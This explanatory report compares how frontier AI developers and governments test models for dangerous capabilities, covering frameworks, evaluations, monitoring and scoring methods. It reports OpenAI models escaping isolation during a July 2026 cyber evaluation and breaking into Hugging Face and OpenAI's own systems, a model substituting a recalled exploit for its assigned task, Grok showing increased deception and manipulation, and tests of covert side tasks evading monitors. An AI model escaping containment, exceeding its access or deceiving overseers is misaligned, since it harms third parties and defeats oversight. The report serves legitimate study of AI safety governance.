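# Uneven oversight of frontier AI models: how safety testing differs between developers and jurisdictions

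## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and by whom?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The skills that let such a model write software or help in a laboratory could also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model to the public, which is called pre-deployment testing. The developer runs most of the tests on its own model, and outside organisations and government institutes run others. No single body is in charge, and the mix of testers varies with the company and the country where it operates.

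The definition of a frontier model is partly a matter of convention. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent checks on AI companies. They define frontier models as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They chose performance because it is more directly related to risk than spending or computing power. Laws tend to use thresholds such as the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than performance.

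### From training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

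During research, the model trains in an isolated environment with no internet connection. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment, training that makes a model act as its developers intend, to prevent harm. Developers can already test intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, for dangerous abilities. They can also test the isolation, as OpenAI does by having teams of its strongest models look for a way out. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and scoring. Ideally, OpenAI said, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear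 power.

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model, often before the public can. At OpenAI, an internally deployed model is no longer isolated and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before giving a model this access, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving, according to 日本時事新聞. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past coding work to see what the new model would do in the same position.

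Safety tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited use by staff, showed failures the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions, and checked it by replaying a small sample of the earlier internal use. Internal deployment therefore served as another test, though it took place on the company's working systems.

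Public release gives people who want to misuse a model access to it. Before release, OpenAI runs a broader set of tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards, and the institute published its results on 1 December. New tools or further training can change what a model can do after launch, and several developers have promised to reassess a model after a major update.

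### What the tests measure

The institute's experiment is an example of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. The experiment examined whether a model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The institute spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

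AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the released model to do. No one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. The results are strong evidence of the models' ability, but much weaker evidence of the danger to a real, staffed company.

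A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections prevent misuse. Testers would switch the protections back on and try to get the same attack out of the model, perhaps by posing as a security firm or by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. The protections include the model's trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. A developer needs both capability and safeguard tests, since whether a very capable model is acceptable may depend on how strong its safeguards are. Capability tests matter more for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot undo the release and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

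Test results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability, through tools, better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. This effort is called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that also tests models, warns that tests without it may significantly underestimate what a model can do. In the Zero Energy test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to break in was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. If the institute had stopped every run after ten hours, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures, even though the model was the same.

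A model that refuses to attack a network can also appear unable to do so. Developers get around this by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In the policy that METR compared, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, justified testing without such protections because an attacker might steal the model or find a "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats the refusals. OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and even then the company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability.

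Developers also run alignment tests, which examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of test situations, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing". Adversarial auditing here means stress-testing a model's behaviour, not auditing a company.

### Who does the testing

A developer knows its model best and can test it at any stage, but it also has a product to launch. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule, and to the limits of any group reviewing its own work. Internal results still have value, but these problems mean that outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

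External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test the model themselves. They bring different expertise and some independence, but they generally need the developer's permission to access a model before release. Brundage and colleagues found that this access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. A newer arrangement places the evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first participants, which will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

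Government institutes do similar work with state resources. UK AISI built its recent network tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the centre for AI testing and standards within the US Commerce Department. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is probably the best argument for giving outside testers early access.

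An evaluator measures what a model does, while an auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. In the network example, an evaluator would attempt the break-in, and an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether the version it tested was the one it released, and whether managers followed their own rules when the results came in. An auditor therefore needs records and interviews with staff as well as access to the model. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic promised a limited audit, in which an outside reviewer would check roughly once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

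### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. It sets out in advance what level of ability is too dangerous and what follows when a model reaches it, which test results alone cannot determine. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. "Critical" covers abilities that could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

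OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. UK AISI later judged its own results consistent with that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This outside confirmation is valuable, but OpenAI itself set the threshold and made the decision to release. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

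Developers can also rewrite these policies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal requirements in mind.

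A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can compare it with the developer's framework to check whether the developer did what it promised, as far as the card's level of detail allows.

### The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024

Much of this practice grew out of promises by developers. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O’Brien) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed them to internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, for all major public releases of new models within its scope. The risks to be tested included biological,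 chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, much like today's system cards.

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. A second group of companies made nearly the same commitments that September, but for them the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model.

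METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Such frameworks spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations initially signed, including Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. By February 2025, the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed further signatories.

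*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) went further than the White House pledges. Signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. However, each company chose its own thresholds and committed to outside evaluations only "as appropriate". By December 2025, METR had counted twenty signatories and twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and seven contained a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

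### Three kinds of unevenness

Two developers in the same country can test for different dangers, put in different amounts of effort, and judge the results against thresholds they wrote themselves. Outside testing can be just as uneven. The Zero Energy results published so far cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

Requirements also differ by jurisdiction. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In the EU, developers can show compliance with the law by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Elsewhere, a company may have few obligations beyond its own pledges, and a government can test only the models it has the access and expertise to examine.

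The last kind of unevenness is between stages of a single model's life, and it can exist even where a developer tests thoroughly before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that outside tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) had all preceded broad internal deployment, while another reported that its outside tests finished only afterwards. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to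 release, so a test required only before release would not have applied to it.

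## How do developers' own safety tests differ?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest comparison of companies' own tests. Its summer edition covers nine developers: five American or American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) and one French (Mistral). The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published. The staff also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned.

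Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

The evidence tables behind the grades are more useful than the grades because they list the tests each company published for one flagship model, often with page references that readers can check. The grades depend partly on what each panellist considers good enough. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That indicator can affect a company's overall score, but it has no bearing on which tests the company published.

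The table below condenses the institute's evidence on five risks.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Nothing reported |
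| Meta, Muse Spark | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested, together with AI research | Nothing reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tested | Tested | Nothing reported | Tested | Tested, together with misalignment |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Tests mentioned, no details | One benchmark score, no risk assessment | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
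| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

A company with an empty row may still have run tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it could not verify what companies told it. Its reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour, although the company's row here is blank. Still, Mistral has published nothing that would help a user or regulator judge whether Mistral Large 3 could help someone make a weapon.

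### Biological and chemical weapons

Leading developers' tests are most elaborate for weapons risks. The developers usually distinguish the risk that a model helps someone make a known weapon from the risk that it helps an expert devise a new one.

Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. It also gave the model long virology tasks and tested whether it could help someone get past companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. The experts found that the model was good at combining published work, but weaker at anything that needed a new approach and too confident that laboratory steps would work. Anthropic could not be sure whether the model had crossed its threshold for known weapons, so it kept the stronger safeguards. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons.

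OpenAI relied more on question sets that use a human score as the threshold. One set has three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave the same questions to 12 scientists with doctorates, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The company rated GPT-5.5's biological and chemical risk as High, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release.

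Meta found that Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information but left out too much at the critical stages to significantly help an attacker with modest resources. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on five kinds of knowledge, from general biology to genetic cloning, but did not assign a risk level.

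Three of these five companies therefore concluded that their model needed the heavier protections. Each company wrote its own threshold, so these conclusions don't show that Gemini is the safest of the group. Google changed its model after the last round of tests, though it described the changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested.

### Cyberattacks

Older cyber tests have become too easy to show the full extent of frontier models' abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a set of 35 hacking challenges when each attempt counted separately, and GPT-5.5 solved so much of OpenAI's professional-level set that the set could no longer measure progress.

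Both companies had added harder tasks. Anthropic asked its model to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five trials for each of 50 crash categories. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical because it could not produce a complete working attack on such software without help.

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 challenges covering cyberattack skills such as reconnaissance and tool development, and on a newer set that simulates whole attacks. The model reached Google's "alert threshold", an early warning placed below the level that calls for a full response. Meta judged the cyber risk from Muse Spark to be moderate. xAI used two public benchmarks. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on a test of finding flaws in real open-source software, but presented the score as a sign of its model's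 skill and drew no conclusion about risk.

Anthropic's tests were extensive, but it made no decision on cyber risk under its main safety policy, which leaves cyberattacks to a second document written with legal requirements in mind. The Future of Life Institute also assessed only one model per company, and the Anthropic model it assessed, Claude Opus 4.7, was not the company's most capable. The more capable Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, whereas Anthropic had tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber abilities in particular during training.

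The June picture of OpenAI was out of date by autumn. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating two weeks later.

Testing such models is itself risky. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the July evaluation that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. This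 monitoring covers every token, or fragment of text, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

### AI research, misalignment and manipulation

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors, perhaps faster than people can check them. Developers have no agreed way to measure this ability. Google used a public benchmark of seven research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, but ran only five because the other two needed internet access. OpenAI used problems from its own work, testing GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from research experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day.

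Anthropic gave more weight to trends and judgment. It looked for signs that AI had doubled the rate at which its models' capabilities improved, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, judged whether Claude Opus 4.7 was close to replacing the company's researchers. This approach addresses the real question more directly than a benchmark does, but outsiders cannot repeat it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google concluded that their models were below the relevant threshold. Meta judged that Muse Spark was too limited for long, creative research, and xAI reported no test.

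Misalignment tests check whether a model deceives people or works against their intentions. Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.7 could carry out forbidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and reviewed records from training and internal use. It called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than earlier models, but found no evidence of severe cases. Google tested its model with four challenges on acting stealthily and eleven on understanding its own situation, and the results stayed below its thresholds.

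xAI measured honesty and flattery, and found that deception and manipulation had both increased in Grok 4.1. It had set no level at which an increase would matter, so the result triggered nothing. This is a weakness that a simple count of tests would miss.

Manipulation received the least attention. Anthropic tested two scenarios, one about discouraging people from voting and one about inflaming political divisions, and concluded that the model would still need a person to direct most of a campaign. Google ran an experiment with human participants and found that, on the measure with the largest effect, the odds that someone changed a belief were 3.6 times as high with the model as in a comparison without AI. Google still placed the model below its alert threshold because the figure was no higher than for the previous Gemini. OpenAI and Meta reported no manipulation tests, although Meta's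 cyber tests included social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access.

### No trials with people on the flagship models

Most of these tests measure a model's own capabilities, but a human uplift trial measures how much the model helps people complete a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a web search, then compare their results on the same task. This matters a good deal for biological weapons, because laboratory work depends on practical skill that written questions capture poorly. Google gave the same reason for its interest in laboratory trials.

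The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models, though some developers had run or joined trials of earlier models. Anthropic ran a controlled trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the direct predecessor of the model in the index. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, comparing novices who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The institute found no mention of such a trial by OpenAI since the system card for GPT-5.

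Older trials are still useful evidence, especially when the newer model is only slightly more capable. But trials take time to organise, and a reassuring result for one model becomes weaker evidence with each successor. A developer that relies on an older trial assumes that the capability added since then makes little difference to a novice doing lab work.

### Safety frameworks: who has one and who decides

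Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither had done so by June 2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed a set of commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Companies that sign agree to define "realistic" baselines for risk, but each company decides what its baselines contain.

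Some frameworks quantify the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's figure is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's second document sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and xAI's framework at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google and Meta give no figure.

Developers differ in how they define the thresholds that trigger action. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly describe an ability in words, and someone at the company has to judge whether the test results match the description. Meta uses benchmark scores to sort models by cyber risk but has not disclosed thresholds for biology and chemistry. xAI has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, but it has not tied them to particular safeguards. Under its framework, the benefits of releasing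 a model may also outweigh the risk a benchmark reveals. A precise threshold is not much use if no consequence is attached to it, whereas Anthropic's vaguer one at least led the company to keep stronger protections when it was unsure.

Each company decides internally whether to stop a release, and some frameworks give little detail about who makes that decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and release, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers, but a committee of the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases, and the company's framework does not specify what power the board has over them. Google's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying which body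 that is, and xAI's framework does not identify a decision-maker.

The staff who prepare the evidence matter too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August, and in September it was working on another that would specify the safety documentation it wants before training continues.

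### Twelve frameworks scored

In a more detailed study from December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

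Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful figure, because it is based on commitments that at least one AI company has already put in writing and does not depend on whether nuclear power is a fair standard for a young industry.

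The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and combining the best of the peers gave 75%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

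Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore, so these percentages do not measure how safe a company is. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have since revised their frameworks. The study is also not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence the institute used for the index's section on frameworks, so the similar results are weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

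### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its requirements if its rivals have weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change must not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

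Anthropic made a similar change to its promise to pause. In 2023 it committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that commitment in 2026. It now promises to delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. It may also justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. When that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

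Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one alone could backfire. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless company will still build the dangerous model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI makes the related argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

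This reasoning is strongest when an equally dangerous model is already available, since withholding a second one then protects few people. It is much weaker for a model that is ahead of all others. Anthropic's policy reflects this by promising delay only when the company has a lead, though Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

This reasoning creates a further problem when every company uses it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because the other two would remain. All three models then stay on the market, although withdrawing all of them would remove the danger. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

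### Is there a race to the lowest standard?

One of the index's reviewers wrote that this conditional approach applies to "all the developers", and the Future of Life Institute concluded that it encourages a race to the bottom. The institute's tables support a narrower claim, because they describe clauses about competitors at OpenAI and Anthropic but show promises at Google and Meta that became weaker with no mention of rivals.

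In its first framework, Google said it "would" put further deployment or development on hold. In the second, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and the latest versions contain no such commitment. In April 2026, Meta changed its instruction for models at the highest risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", and its instruction for models one level down from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

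Four leading developers have weakened their safety promises. This could be the start of a race to the lowest standard, in which one company drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it and others follow until they all resemble the least careful. Or the companies may have decided separately that they had promised more than they could deliver. The reviewers cite changes in wording, but they do not identify a safeguard that a company removed in response to a rival.

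Developers have not all dropped to the lowest level of testing. Mistral and DeepSeek have released prominent models without publishing dangerous-capability tests, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still publish many, and Meta has expanded its testing. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step it describes as harmful to its competitive position. However, OpenAI made these decisions after its models had broken into another company, so they are weak evidence of what a developer does when the only pressure comes from competitors.

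The evidence therefore shows that developers have weakened their promises, but not yet that testing has collapsed. Companies may find it easier to lower their standards by rewriting their frameworks than by using the competitor clauses. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, whereas a company that rewrites its framework may explain very little. Stelling and colleagues found that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a weakening of standards.

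Developers say they would accept stricter limits if everyone did. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. OpenAI has since called for joint action by developers alongside government measures to change developers' incentives. Its latest proposal is a series of capability limits that no developer could exceed without showing that its safeguards were adequate. It has not said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show.

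## Can one developer's results be compared with another's?

A capability limit that applied to every developer would need test results that mean the same thing at every company, and at present they often do not. Two companies can each report a model as "below threshold" for cyberattacks even though one model is much more dangerous than the other. The companies may have set different tasks, allowed different numbers of attempts or set different thresholds, or one may have tested a version of its model that refused many of the questions.

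### One virology test, two pass marks

Several developers use a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same week, uses the experts' average instead. A score of 25% would therefore count as notable at Anthropic but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

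Neither company's newest model was near that gap. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Astra 56%. The two-point difference probably means nothing, because Anthropic's scores moved by more than that when it updated its version of the test. Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. xAI gave Grok 4.1 only the questions without images, so its score is for a different test with the same name.

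A shared test can also stop measuring what its designers intended. Both companies ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

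### Different lines for cyber risk

Differences between companies' thresholds matter more when the thresholds are defined in words. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating. A reader could easily conclude from these ratings that Astra was far more dangerous.

The two definitions do not support that conclusion. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, as Astra can, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Anthropic's higher tier requires a model to combine completely autonomous operations, new offensive capabilities and "adaptive persistence", which roughly means keeping a foothold as conditions change. A model that could find and exploit such flaws on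 its own, but could not keep its foothold, would be Critical at OpenAI and in the lower tier at Anthropic.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Claude Mythos Preview found unknown flaws and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. That comes close to what OpenAI counts as Critical. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the newer Mythos 5.1 had not yet shown new offensive capability, though it still added safeguards for the public version. Readers can therefore learn little from the tier alone about how Mythos 5.1 compares with Astra.

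### One attempt or twelve

Suppose a model solves a hacking task 20% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 93%. One company could report 20% (called pass@1) and another 93% (pass@12) for the same ability.

The table applies this calculation to the attempt counts that three developers have reported for cyber tests.

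| Developer and model | Test | How attempts count | Result for a task the model solves 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cybench | Average over 10 attempts | 20% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CVE-Bench | Average over 3 attempts | 20% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Professional-level hacking challenges | At least one success in 12 | 93% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | One attempt, and at least one success in 4 | 20% and 59% |
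| Meta, Muse Spark | Cybench | One attempt, up to at least one success in 30 | 20% to 99.9% |

Even careful readers can confuse these measures. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's Cybench result as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another. The mistake makes little difference for Opus 4.7, which scored 96% on single attempts, but for the model in the example it would mean reporting 89% instead of 20%.

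A reader also cannot convert between a model's average score on one attempt and its score when allowed 12 attempts without seeing results for each task. A model that averages 20% on one attempt may have a one-in-five chance of solving each task every time it tries, in which case 12 attempts raise its score to 93%. It may instead always solve a fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case its score stays at 20%.

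ExploitBench shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI and Anthropic each made five attempts per flaw in a standard run. OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if the model managed to run code of its choice in any of the five attempts, and Astra scored 100%. Anthropic reported, among other measures, the share of all attempts in which Mythos 5.1 achieved this, which was 222 of 410, or 54%. These percentages exaggerate the gap between the two models. A model with a 54% chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 98% of the time. Mythos 5.1's true figure under OpenAI's rule may be lower than that, because its successes were probably concentrated on the easier flaws.

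Which count is more useful depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer can easily retry and see when an exploit works, so one success in 12 attempts may be enough. An intruder in a closely monitored network may get only one attempt.

### Tools, time and settings

Developers also equip their models differently for testing. Meta ran its sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without external tools and treated the results as a lower bound. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 specialist biology software and search tools for its long virology tasks. In cyber tests, Meta's model could install more software as it worked, while Google used a program that made Gemini plan in several stages before acting.

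Giving a model more time to reason can lower its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests with Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it. Google would have underestimated the model if it had tested only this seemingly stronger mode. Telling a model to keep trying can raise its score slightly. When Mythos 5.1 gave up early on ExploitBench, Anthropic's software automatically told it to continue, and the average number of steps it completed rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16.

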